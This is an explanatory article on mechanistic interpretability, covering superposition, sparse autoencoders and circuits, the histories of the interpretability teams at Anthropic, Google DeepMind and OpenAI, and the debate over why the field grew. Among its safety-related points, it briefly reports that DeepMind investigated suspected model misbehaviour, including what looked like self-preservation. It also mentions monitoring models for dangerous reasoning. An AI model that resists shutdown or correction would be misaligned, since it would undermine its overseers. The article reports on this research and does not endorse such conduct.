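# Interpretability Teams at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the Growth of Their Field

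## Interpretability research and the dispute over its growth

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, image recognition and most other current AI. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have published many of the field's best-known results, but universities, non-profits, start-ups and independent researchers also work on it. The field grew from a handful of people around 2020 to hundreds by 2025. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that by September 2026 every leading AI developer had a team trying to work out what its own systems were doing. People disagree about why the field grew and how much of that growth the three companies caused.

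### Why a trained network is opaque

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a stored number (a weight), adds up the results and passes on the total, usually replacing it with zero if it is negative. Developers choose the network's layout, the data and a training procedure, but they do not set the weights by hand. The procedure adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs are good. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out that developers only have to design this process, and that they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

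In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, contrasts AI models with ordinary software. A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote the code for tipping. Amodei compares training a model to growing a plant, where the grower sets the conditions but nobody can predict the plant's exact shape.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) note in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a researcher can read every weight in a model, repeat any experiment exactly and change any number at any point in the calculation. A biologist with the same access would know every reaction in every cell of the body. But the researcher lacks a description of the model short enough to reason with. One equation and a starting position can replace an endless list of measurements of an idealised pendulum, but nobody has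 anything like that equation for a large language model.

Guessing doesn't work well either. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. A person would add and carry, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Researchers understood this only after the fact.

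Interpretability researchers study a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes an input. Activations change with every picture or sentence, while the network's weights stay fixed once training ends. Researchers record the activations, search for meaningful patterns, and alter them to see whether the output changes.

### Wheels, windows and cars

InceptionV1 is an image-recognition network with around 10,000 neurons, few enough, according to the online journal Distill, for a group of people to try to study one by one. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found a neuron in one of its middle layers that responds to cars. They followed the weights backwards and found that it gets its input from neurons that respond to wheels and neurons that respond to windows. It fires when the wheels are at the bottom of a patch of the picture and the windows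 are at the top.

"Car" here is a feature, meaning a direction or pattern in the activations that corresponds to a concept a person can recognise. It is called a direction because a feature can be a particular mixture of many neurons rather than a single one. The wheel, window and car features, together with the weights that join them, form a circuit, a group of connected features or components that carries out an identifiable computation. Language models have circuits too. Amodei describes one that answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" triggers "Austin".

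Claims about circuits are testable, which is much of their appeal. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. Olah and colleagues went further with another family of InceptionV1 neurons, which respond to curves. They set all the weights by hand, based on their understanding of the mechanism, and the handmade version behaved much like the original.

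In the layer after the car neuron, InceptionV1 spreads the car feature over a number of neurons that mostly respond to dogs, instead of using a second pure car detector. Elsewhere in the network, a single neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Neurons like this make circuits very hard to read because if one neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections.

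Superposition occurs when a network stores more features than it has neurons, so that single neurons respond to unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) produced it on purpose in tiny networks whose features were all known in advance. One network had only two dimensions, meaning two numbers, in which to store five features. When all five features were present most of the time, the trained network represented the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

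The arithmetic shows how much features interfere with each other and why the network still works. Each feature has a direction, W, and a strength, x, and the activations are the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … over whatever features are present. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon lie 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) on each of its two neighbours, and at about −0.81 on the two directions further round. Setting negative numbers to zero removes the −0.81s, and a small threshold removes the 0.31s. This works as long as few features are present together, because the errors add up when several are. Larger networks also have far more room, because the number of directions at *nearly* right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, n, although only n directions can be at exactly right angles. Rare features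 are the natural ones to give overlapping directions, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions.

Elhage and colleagues were cautious about how far this applies to real networks, and they did not claim to have settled what a feature is. They thought it too strict to require that a feature be a concept people recognise, since a network that predicts protein structure might rely on a chemical pattern that no chemist yet understands. Instead, they treated features as properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this definition was slightly circular.

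The sparse autoencoder is the field's best-known attempt to undo superposition. Researchers train this small network to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Amodei reports that Anthropic used the method to find over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model, and thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more. Anthropic staff then amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the altered model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. That is decent evidence that this feature, at least, affects the model's behavior.

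### Four meanings of one label

Work on circuits and sparse autoencoders usually goes by the name mechanistic interpretability: research that explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. People use the phrase more loosely than that, though. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four senses:

- The narrow technical sense covers only research that finds causal mechanisms inside the network. One example explains how a language model continues "ABABA" with "B": some components find an earlier "A", and others pick up what came after it.
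- The broad technical sense covers any research on a model's weights or activations, causal or not. A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads something like a word's part of speech off the activations, counts here. It fails the narrow test because it shows only that the information is present, and the model may never use it.
- The narrow cultural sense covers whatever the mechanistic interpretability community produces, by whatever method. This community formed around Olah's work and around online forums concerned with the risks of AI.
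- The broad cultural sense covers all interpretability research on AI, and on language models especially.

Some researchers want the technical sense to be stricter still. One proposal would require a complete causal path from input to output, which would exclude the "ABABA" result and most other early work. Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for causal explanations that evidence could refute. Surveys tend to define the field more broadly. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) includes steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, but excludes methods that only vary the input and observe the output. Its scope is close to the broad technical sense.

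Estimates of the field's size depend heavily on which term is used. For *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched the Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for work from 2024. "Mechanistic interpretability" returned 23 publications, "interpretable machine learning" 960 and "explainable artificial intelligence" 1,963. The largest count is about 85 times the smallest, and neither is a good measure of the field. The smallest leaves out papers that study a network's internals without using the phrase, along with the blog and forum posts where much of the early work appeared. The largest includes many methods that don't examine a network's internals.

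Who founded the field also depends on which sense is used. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the phrase to Chris Olah, who first used it publicly in 2020, while at OpenAI, to distinguish circuit work from methods that highlight the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. In the narrow cultural sense, the field therefore begins with a company team. In the narrow technical sense, its origin is less clear. A central causal technique, activation patching, copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another to see which of them matter. Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues were the first to apply it to neural networks, also in 2020. In a popular guide, the researcher Neel Nanda traced the technique to a later paper, from 2022, and classed the technique as mechanistic but not the paper, which suggests the boundary was unclear. In either of the broad senses, the field starts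 earlier, with people who studied language-processing networks from about 2016. Their two leading conferences have had a dedicated track for such work since 2020, according to *From Insights to Actions* (2024).

If the field is defined as the community around Olah and his colleagues, the claim that companies founded it is nearly true by definition, and no evidence could count against it. Counting papers that use the phrase is also unreliable, because the count can rise without new research. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe language-processing researchers adopting the label for the kind of work they already did, when students and funders were looking for it, and forum authors starting to submit to academic conferences. Both changes would look like growth. The technical senses are safer for arguments about causes, provided that "the community" means the people and "the field" means the research.

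### Size, direction and rate of discovery

*Zoom In*, published in March 2020, had six authors, all at OpenAI. The review by Sharkey and colleagues, published in January 2025, had 29 authors from 19 organisations, and only five of the 29 gave Anthropic or Google DeepMind as their affiliation. Author lists are not headcounts, and a review meant to collect many perspectives will have a long one, but the research clearly spread well beyond the companies.

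One explanation for the field's growth is that the three companies supplied staff, computing power, access to models and publicity on a scale nobody else could match, and the field grew around their work. Another is that researchers built on earlier findings, methods and tools, whoever had made them, and the companies were among many contributors. A third is that the spread of powerful AI created worry, regulatory pressure and grant money, which pushed both companies and academics into the subject.

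All three explanations can be partly true, and people who write about the field often draw on more than one. Amodei says that Anthropic made interpretability central from its founding and urges Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into it, which makes sense only if company resources matter. But he also says that Anthropic found its use for sparse autoencoders in parallel with others, and that outsiders can do many parts of the work without huge computing resources. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, argue for the demand explanation, saying that the pressure to understand models grows as they become larger and more consequential. They offer this as an interpretation of a publication trend, and their counts cannot test it. One cause can also produce another. If public worry about AI led companies to hire interpretability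 researchers, the two explanations are compatible, and the useful question is what would have happened with the worry but without the companies.

It also matters whether an explanation is for the field's size (its people, papers and dollars), its direction (the choice of topics and methods) or its rate of discovery (how much researchers find out in a given time). A single cause can change one of these without changing the others. Grants for students, for example, add people but don't necessarily determine what they study. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that a flurry of follow-up work came after Anthropic published promising results with sparse autoencoders in 2023. That could have happened without anyone new joining the field.

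The rate of discovery is the hardest to measure because it has no natural unit. Khanbayov and Kurban counted 27 papers with mechanistic interpretability as a keyword at five large AI conferences in 2024 and 100 in 2025, but this measures publications rather than how much researchers learned. Sharkey and colleagues suggest a better measure in their list of the field's goals, which include monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, predicting how a model will act in new situations, and extracting knowledge that a model has and people lack. In early 2025, after several years of growth in the field, they judged that it still had a considerable way to go on most of these goals.

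Concentrating people and computing power in a few companies would speed up discovery most if research has increasing returns, meaning that doubling a field's inputs more than doubles its output. This could be true where one large team with engineers and a commercial model can run experiments that the same people could not run if they were spread across ten universities. It would not be true where extra researchers mostly repeat each other's experiments on the same small models, because the field would then grow without producing findings much faster.

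## How Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI built their teams

Good evidence on the size of the three companies' interpretability teams is scarce. Anthropic gave a headcount in June 2024 and doesn't appear to have given one since. Google DeepMind has given a range, but only for the larger safety team that includes its interpretability researchers. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published any figure, although a former manager there has described a team of four. Job notices, lists of papers and the careers of individual researchers fill some of the gaps.

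Researchers have moved between the three labs. Chris Olah led OpenAI's interpretability team and later Anthropic's interpretability research. Neel Nanda worked on two of Anthropic's first interpretability papers before he led Google DeepMind's team.

### Anthropic

Olah worked on mechanistic interpretability first at Google and then at OpenAI, where his team wrote *Zoom In* and began the series on circuits that Distill published between March 2020 and April 2021. He and Dario Amodei left with other OpenAI staff to start Anthropic in 2021. Interpretability was central to the company from the start, and Amodei says the founders decided to focus this research on language models.

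The circuits series had dealt with image recognition, so the new team had to start again with transformers, the network design behind almost all current language models. Amodei says that in 2021 they worked out some of the basic mathematics, built the software, and quickly found mechanisms for copying text and continuing sequences. Superposition then stalled their progress until they turned to sparse autoencoders.

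The team publishes on its own website, Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*. It would previously have submitted its work to Distill, which had stopped publishing. Alongside its first paper, in December 2021, the team posted exercises for learners, rough video talks, and a description of Garcon, its in-house software for running interpretability experiments on large models. Outsiders without a large model could use the exercises right away but had less use for the description of Garcon.

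In July 2023 Olah advertised for more staff with deep scientific or engineering experience who had already tried some mechanistic interpretability, for instance by replicating a published result. But he added that most of the team had come from other fields, including physics, biology and neuroscience, and told people not to let inexperience put them off. One team member had switched from astronomy about a year earlier, and another had just paused a PhD to join full time. At least some of Anthropic's early hiring therefore brought new people into the field, rather than just moving interpretability researchers out of universities.

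Anthropic's recruitment post *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (June 2024) gives the only firm headcount. The team had 18 members, with the largest group in San Francisco and the rest in Boston, New York, Seattle and London. It was looking for at least five senior engineers and two managers, who would have enlarged it by almost 40%.

Anthropic wanted engineers because its interpretability research had come to need more engineering. Anthropic says its early papers needed relatively little, but by late 2023 the team was training sparse autoencoders on 100 terabytes of data, and shuffling the data alone took days. Money probably gave companies less of an advantage in 2021 than in 2024.

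Eighteen is still the best available figure for the team's size, since the higher estimates have no published source. The team has kept recruiting, however. Anthropic's job notice *Expression of Interest: Research Manager, Interpretability*, which was online in January 2026, calls the team "fast-growing" and invites applications from research engineers and scientists, though no manager's post was open at the time. It names Olah as research lead and makes managers responsible for hiring, careers and day-to-day execution. The advertised salary for a manager was $340,000 to $425,000, which few universities could match. The notice also says that Anthropic expects the most important AI research to be "big science", with one cohesive team working on a few large projects. This arrangement should work well if interpretability has increasing returns.

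The team's main papers, going by Anthropic's own lists, moved from tiny models to commercial ones:

- *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (December 2021) reverse-engineered very small transformers.
- *In-Context Learning and Induction Heads* (March 2022) proposed that induction heads, the components that continue "ABABA" with "B", are the main reason language models can pick up patterns from their prompts.
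- *Softmax Linear Units* (June 2022) changed the rule that turns a neuron's total into its output, which raised the share of neurons that match understandable concepts.
- *Toy Models of Superposition* (September 2022) produced superposition on purpose in tiny networks.
- *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (January 2023) used similar networks to study overfitting, in which a network fits its training data too closely to do well on new data.
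- *Towards Monosemanticity* (October 2023) used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from a transformer with a single layer.
- *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024) applied the same technique to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model several orders of magnitude larger.
- Two papers from 2025, one on methods and one on the "biology" of a language model, joined features into circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced examples of multi-step reasoning and planning.
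- *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, which the team's page featured in late 2026, investigates why models sometimes act as if they had emotions.
- *A global workspace in language models*, from the same page, reports that Claude has an internal workspace whose contents don't all appear in its output.
- *Natural Language Autoencoders*, also from that page, trains Claude to translate its activations into readable text.

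On the same page, Anthropic says that its early work mapped the internal mechanisms of models and that it now increasingly applies its methods to real models to understand why they behave as they do. The page lists 35 interpretability posts, compared with 50 from the company's alignment team and 20 from its science team. Posts vary too much in length and importance for these counts to measure size, but interpretability is clearly still a substantial part of Anthropic's research. Amodei has set a target for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He says that Anthropic is also investing in interpretability start-ups.

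### Google DeepMind

DeepMind had interpretability researchers well before Nanda arrived. One of them was Tom McGrath, who worked there from 2019 to late 2023. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, says in its profile *Thomas McGrath* that he studied both language models and AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. The team's founding date and original size don't seem to be public.

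DeepMind's language model interpretability team existed by February 2023, when AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research, introduced Nanda as about to join it. He was then working independently and writing material to help newcomers enter the field. The episode covered three papers from his research, including the first two papers on Anthropic's list above, so he had learned part of the subject on a competitor's projects.

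Nanda expected to remain an individual researcher. A few months after he joined, the team's leader stepped down and Nanda took over with no management experience, according to Hindustan Times' *How Neel Nanda came to lead a Google DeepMind team*. He had been at the company for about two and a half years when Robert Wiblin interviewed him in July 2025 for a podcast by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, although Wiblin credits him with four.

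In August 2024, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) reported in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* that their safety team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024, so it had almost doubled in under two years (1.39 × 1.37 ≈ 1.9). A reader asked how large the team was and was told that anything between 30 and 50 people was defensible, depending on where one drew the boundaries. Working backwards gives 16 to 26 people at the start of 2023, but this estimate is rough because the growth rates rest on one fairly arbitrary choice of boundary.

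Interpretability was one subteam within that group, so it must have had fewer than 30 to 50 people. Google DeepMind hasn't said exactly how many, and the growth rates may not apply to the subteam. These numbers don't show whether it was larger or smaller than Anthropic's team of 18.

It was an important subteam, though. Shah and colleagues describe interpretability as one of their three "big bets" of the previous 18 months, along with better supervision of AI systems and tests for dangerous capabilities. The team's papers from this period covered several different problems:

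- *Tracr* offered a way to build transformers whose workings researchers know in advance, so that they can check whether an interpretability method gets the right answer. Fewer people used it than the team had hoped, because the models it builds are quite different from trained ones.
- *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* applied methods from small models to Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. It explained a good deal about how the model gets from the correct answer in a multiple-choice question to the letter beside it.
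- *Fact Finding* tried to explain how models recall facts. It failed to do so, but it ruled out some simple hypotheses.
- *AtP\** made activation patching cheaper. Ordinary patching needs a separate run for every component of the model, whereas an approximation called attribution patching covers all of them with two forward passes and one backward pass. The paper diagnosed and fixed two problems with the approximation.

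The team then concentrated on sparse autoencoders. It published two new designs, Gated and JumpReLU, which reproduced a model's activations more accurately than earlier designs with the same number of active features. In blinded studies, their features were no harder to interpret than those of the earlier designs.

In 2024 it also released Gemma Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders for every layer of two versions of Gemma 2. Gemma 2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and inspect its parameters. Shah and colleagues thought these versions were small enough for academics to use fairly easily but large enough to behave in interesting ways, and they hoped outside researchers would adopt them as standard. Gemma Scope was company-funded work that the rest of the field could build on.

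Google DeepMind has also trained many researchers who don't work for it. By August 2024, Nanda's trainees at MATS had produced more than ten papers. According to Wiblin's 2025 interview, Nanda had mentored 50 junior researchers, seven of whom worked at major AI companies. Some of the others may have left the field. MATS's *Neel Nanda* still put the number of alumni at about 50 in June 2026.

Nanda told Wiblin that he had persuaded Josh Engels to leave an interpretability PhD a few years early and join his team at Google DeepMind. The move gave the team another researcher without making the field any larger.

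In 2025 Google DeepMind advertised jobs in a new subteam, Applied Interpretability, which would use model internals to make its products safer. By then the main interpretability team was moving away from sparse autoencoders and towards work that researchers can test on today's models and connect to a concrete safety goal. Nanda (2025) called this approach pragmatic interpretability in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

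The team's later projects fit that description. Shah and Farquhar (2026) say in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the team helped put probes into Gemini, the company's main AI model, to guard against misuse. It also investigated suspicious behaviour by models, and in one case found that ambiguous instructions explained what had looked like self-preservation. The team hasn't dropped sparse autoencoders entirely, since it included them in Gemma Scope 2, a new release for outside researchers.

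Interpretability was one of seven research areas in that summary, and *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026) advertised jobs in all seven. Nanda was still in charge in October 2026. The whole safety team had advised on more than 70 pieces of outside work in two years, but it gave no new headcount.

### OpenAI

OpenAI had an early lead in mechanistic interpretability, but Olah, who ran that work, left for Anthropic within about a year of publishing *Zoom In*. Nick Cammarata, the paper's second author, stayed and later started OpenAI's work on automated interpretability, which uses one AI model to explain the parts of another.

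William Saunders joined OpenAI's alignment team in 2021. He first worked on language models that find mistakes in other models' answers, and then turned an idea of Cammarata's into a method for explaining features automatically. The results on neurons were modest. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 Cammarata interpreted 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, or about 5,200 neurons.

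OpenAI then promoted Saunders to manage a team of four, which studied how features behave in context and released an open-source tool called Transformer Debugger. He resigned in February 2024. Four seems to be the only published size for any interpretability group at OpenAI, and it excludes employees elsewhere in the company who studied model internals. It isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 18, but it is no evidence that OpenAI had rebuilt to Anthropic's scale after staff left to found that company.

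By then the alignment team had become the Superalignment team, which OpenAI disbanded in May 2024 after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. In June OpenAI published the group's largest interpretability result, a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4. OpenAI's publications therefore made its interpretability work look strongest just after it had broken up the group responsible. Papers appear months after companies make staffing decisions, so yearly publication counts are a poor guide to how much a company is investing at the time.

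Some of the work continued at OpenAI. Leo Gao, the GPT-4 paper's first author, was also the first of six authors on *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, which OpenAI published in November 2025. None of the six had co-written *Zoom In*. They trained language models in which almost all the weights were zero, so that each neuron had only a few dozen connections, whereas Anthropic tried to untangle ordinary networks.

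They tested these models on simple tasks, and for each task they cut away as much of the model as they could without spoiling its performance. One task was to close a piece of quoted text in the programming language Python, where a single quotation mark must end what a single mark began and a double mark must end what a double mark began. The circuit they found works as follows:

1. The model encodes single and double quotation marks in separate channels.
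2. Two neurons turn this into one signal that a quotation mark is present and another for its type.
3. An attention step, which carries information forward from earlier in the text, finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end.
4. The model predicts the matching mark.

The circuit still did the task when the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when they deleted the circuit's few connections. This is strong evidence that they had found the mechanism the model actually used, at least for a very simple task. Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size made it less capable but easier to interpret, and this trade-off improved in larger models.

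OpenAI acknowledged that these models were far smaller than its commercial ones and inefficient to train, and that much of what they computed remained unexplained. The researchers planned to try larger models, and suggested extracting sparse circuits from ordinary networks as a more efficient approach. Published follow-up work from 2026 is hard to find, so the standing of OpenAI's team is the least clear of the three.

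OpenAI's most public dispute about transparency in 2026 was over its dismissal of three researchers. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang had warned colleagues about new model designs that could be harder to understand or control. OpenAI says it dismissed them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns, but the three dispute this account. They weren't a circuits team, so their dismissal doesn't show that OpenAI cut its mechanistic interpretability work. The case began with suspicions that they had discussed the designs with an outside safety researcher, and it shows how little outsiders can learn about a company's newest models without its permission.

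### Former staff and Goodfire

Several people who built the companies' teams now work elsewhere. Saunders co-wrote the January 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues, which gave his affiliation as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. McGrath co-founded Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, and is its chief scientist. Goodfire says its staff include founding members of the interpretability efforts at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Cammarata has also joined Goodfire, which investors valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

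These moves make it hard to credit any one company with a discovery. Google and OpenAI paid Olah while he developed the approach that Anthropic then expanded, and Goodfire benefits from experience its staff gained at Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

In October 2026 Cammarata argued that researchers, himself included, had misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into single neurons, an idea he had helped to spread. The best-known example is the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a pointed, V-shaped outline, because it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect.

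He also went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and estimated that about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons had one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a newer open-weight model, his preliminary estimate was about 90%, counting a neuron's positive and negative responses separately.

The blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the old figure of 1.7% and the new one don't measure the same thing, so the rise may be less impressive than it looks. Nanda thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose. He also worries that a neuron can have an obvious meaning by itself and still play an unexpected part in combination with others. Some OpenAI staff outside interpretability called the essay historic, while specialists, including Gao, were much more cautious. Their caution seems right until Goodfire publishes the promised technical paper.

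Anthropic's team has focused on resolving superposition, according to its job notice, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI both put major work into undoing it with sparse autoencoders. If Cammarata is correct, the three companies would have strongly influenced the field's direction while giving it a partly mistaken account of the problem, and their investment would have sped up discovery less than the number of papers suggests.

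## The case that company investment drove the field

Amodei, Anthropic's engineers and some academics outside the companies have each made part of the case that company investment drove the field's growth. Together, their points make an argument with four premises, each of which evidence could refute:

1. The three companies employed more people to work on interpretability full time than anyone else did. A list of full-time researchers would refute this if it showed universities or non-profits with equally large teams.
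2. They supplied computing power and models that others lacked. This would be false if outsiders had reached the field's main results at about the same time, with open-weight models and ordinary university budgets.
3. Their publicity drew in newcomers and money. This would be wrong if students and funders had started arriving before the companies' best-known papers, or if most of them gave other reasons for coming.
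4. Without the companies, the field would have been much smaller or would have grown much later. It would count against this if a similar area of AI research had grown just as fast with no company behind it, or if interpretability kept growing after a company pulled back.

The case depends mostly on the claim about what would have happened without the companies, which could be false even if the other claims are true. A company can hire someone who would have done the same research at a university, or publicise a paper that students would have found anyway.

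### Evidence for the premises

The staffing claim has decent support, at least for 2024. Anthropic estimated in its April 2024 *Circuits Updates* that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability, 17 of them at Anthropic. That leaves 33 elsewhere, so at most one other organisation could have had a team as large. But the estimate is rough, comes from an employer that was recruiting at the time, and probably leaves out many students and trainees.

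The claim about computing power and models is harder to judge. In its June 2024 recruitment post, Anthropic predicted that engineering would be one of the major bottlenecks to progress, which would favour whoever can pay for engineers. Companies can also redesign the models they study. Anthropic set up a small working group to look for model designs that are easier to interpret, and placed it partly in the team that trains its models. One of the group's targets was a standard step that rescales activations and makes circuits harder to trace. Outsiders can try such ideas on their own small models but can't build them into a commercial one.

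However, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) supports Amodei's view that outsiders can do much of the work. It suggests that academia may be particularly well suited to this work, because researchers can improve the techniques without the largest models and can publish the results as papers. If so, the companies' advantage covers only part of the field.

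Saphra and Wiegreffe are useful sources on publicity because they work outside the three companies and criticise the newer community for overlooking earlier research. They still credit that community with the field's popularity and much of its current growth, and they write that older language researchers couldn't deny its energy and resources. But the companies were only one part of that community. Many of its members joined because they feared that AI threatened human survival, and charities gave millions of dollars in research grants. Some of those people and that money might have arrived without the companies.

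They do credit Anthropic with influencing the field's direction rather than its size. They also think that if AI safety researchers turned against mechanistic interpretability, many people might leave and some of the money could disappear, though others would carry on. If they are right, the field depends on beliefs about AI risk, perhaps as much as on any employer.

There is no direct evidence of what would have happened without the companies, but Amodei gives a reason to think progress would at least have come later. In April 2025 he bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced models within 5 to 10 years. But he also thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. This is why Anthropic set a 2027 target and why he urged the other two companies to allocate more resources.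 On this view, company money matters mainly because it speeds up progress. However, he was promoting his own company's programme, and his belief that more money would help does not show how much it had already helped.

Progress also led to some of the investment. Anthropic says that it didn't know whether sparse autoencoders would work when it started on them, that successful experiments made it more confident, and that it then paid for the infrastructure to run larger ones. It generally waits until an idea has worked before spending this way. Crediting investment with all the progress that came alongside it would therefore overstate its effect.

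### Why companies pay for it

A company can sell AI models without knowing how they work, but safety commitments are one reason to pay for interpretability research. In 2024 Anthropic said that its interpretability team thought about its plans in terms of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed the company to reaching safety milestones before developing or deploying models above corresponding levels of capability. Amodei expects examinations of a model's internals to become a key part of how Anthropic tests its most capable models. Day to day, the research is less closely tied to these commitments, and the team describes it as very exploratory.

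Another motive is money. Amodei writes that Anthropic will try to apply interpretability commercially "to create a unique advantage", especially in industries that place a high value on explanations for decisions. His essay mentions mortgage assessments, where opaque models can't be used because the law requires explainable decisions. He then tells competitors that they should invest more too if they don't want Anthropic to have this advantage. A company interested only in profit would have little reason to warn its rivals, so he probably meant this at least partly to get them to spend more on safety.

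Delaney and colleagues studied the companies' incentives from outside. They doubt that most customers will notice interpretability research, but think it helps with hiring because it impresses technical recruits. It is also fairly safe to publish, whereas work on defending models against attack can help attackers. A better understanding of models could also improve products, though only indirectly.

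Regulation gives companies reasons both for and against investing in interpretability. A company that understands its models well would find it easier to comply with rules that require explainable decisions. But good interpretability tools could also encourage governments to introduce such rules sooner, which a company might not want.

All three companies had these incentives, yet Anthropic did most of the published interpretability work. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers the companies released between January 2022 and July 2024. Mechanistic interpretability made up 24%, second to work on improving human feedback, at 39%. They credit Anthropic with 12 of 17 interpretability papers but elsewhere give the total as 19. Its share was therefore between 63% and 71%.

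They suggest that this focus may reflect Anthropic's own values and history rather than corporate incentives in general. That seems likely, because Google DeepMind and OpenAI faced much the same regulators and competed for much the same recruits. The investment argument would then apply mostly to one company, and perhaps to a few founders who had wanted to do this research before they had a company to fund it.

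### Did publicity outrun the results?

Some critics accept that companies made the field grow but think it grew too much. If money and publicity can make a field grow, they can make it grow more than its results justify.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) make the case most bluntly in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for the online publication AI Frontiers. Under the heading "High Investment, No Returns", they write that companies and research institutes have put talent and millions of dollars into interpretability over the past 15 years, and that no finding has yet held up over time. They want the attention the field receives to depend on its track record, not primarily on "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". They recommend putting fewer resources into mechanistic interpretability and planning on the assumption that it won't work.

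Part of their argument is that any explanation of a leading model short enough to use will leave out unusual cases, which is where risks often arise. The model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can take in perhaps a paragraph of explanation. They reason that if a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, developers could probably have built a far smaller model to do the same job. They would rather begin with patterns across many neurons, much as meteorologists study weather without tracing every molecule.

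This is a good argument against expecting a complete explanation of a large model, but a weaker one against expecting explanations of single behaviours, which can be short. OpenAI's account of how a model closes a quotation mark has only four steps, although that model was far smaller than a commercial one.

The rest of the AI Frontiers essay is a list of disappointments:

- Feature visualisations, which show what activates a neuron, often look abstract and strange unless researchers pick the best ones.
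- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model, but the maps barely changed when researchers set some of its layers to random values.
- A neuron in BERT, an older language model, seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers tried a different dataset.
- Google DeepMind's study of Chinchilla took months, and the components it identified did worse after a slight change in the format of the task.
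- Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

The failure of saliency maps is poor evidence against circuits, because Olah had distinguished circuit work from them. The Chinchilla and sparse autoencoder results are better evidence, because they came from Google DeepMind, which had little to gain by making its own methods look bad. They also show that company teams publicise some failures too.

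Findings in this field get revised. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes research on how small networks learn group operations, a mathematical family that includes modular addition. One team proposed an explanation in 2023, a second argued in 2024 that it was incomplete, and a third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete and offered a broader account that covered them. The first two explanations failed to last by Hendrycks and Hiscott's standard, but science normally improves through this kind of revision.

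Stephen Casper of MIT, posting as scasper (2024), had made a narrower criticism in *EIS XIII* a year before their essay. He was not hostile to the field, and later co-wrote the review by Sharkey and colleagues with staff from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. About two weeks before Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, he listed ten things that its next paper on sparse autoencoders might achieve and gave each a probability, p. The paper achieved three. Under his scoring rule, it gained 1 − p points for each thing it achieved and lost p points for each thing it didn't, for a total of −0.74. With three achievements, that total means his ten probabilities must have added up to 3.74. He had therefore expected between three and four achievements, and the paper fell only slightly short.

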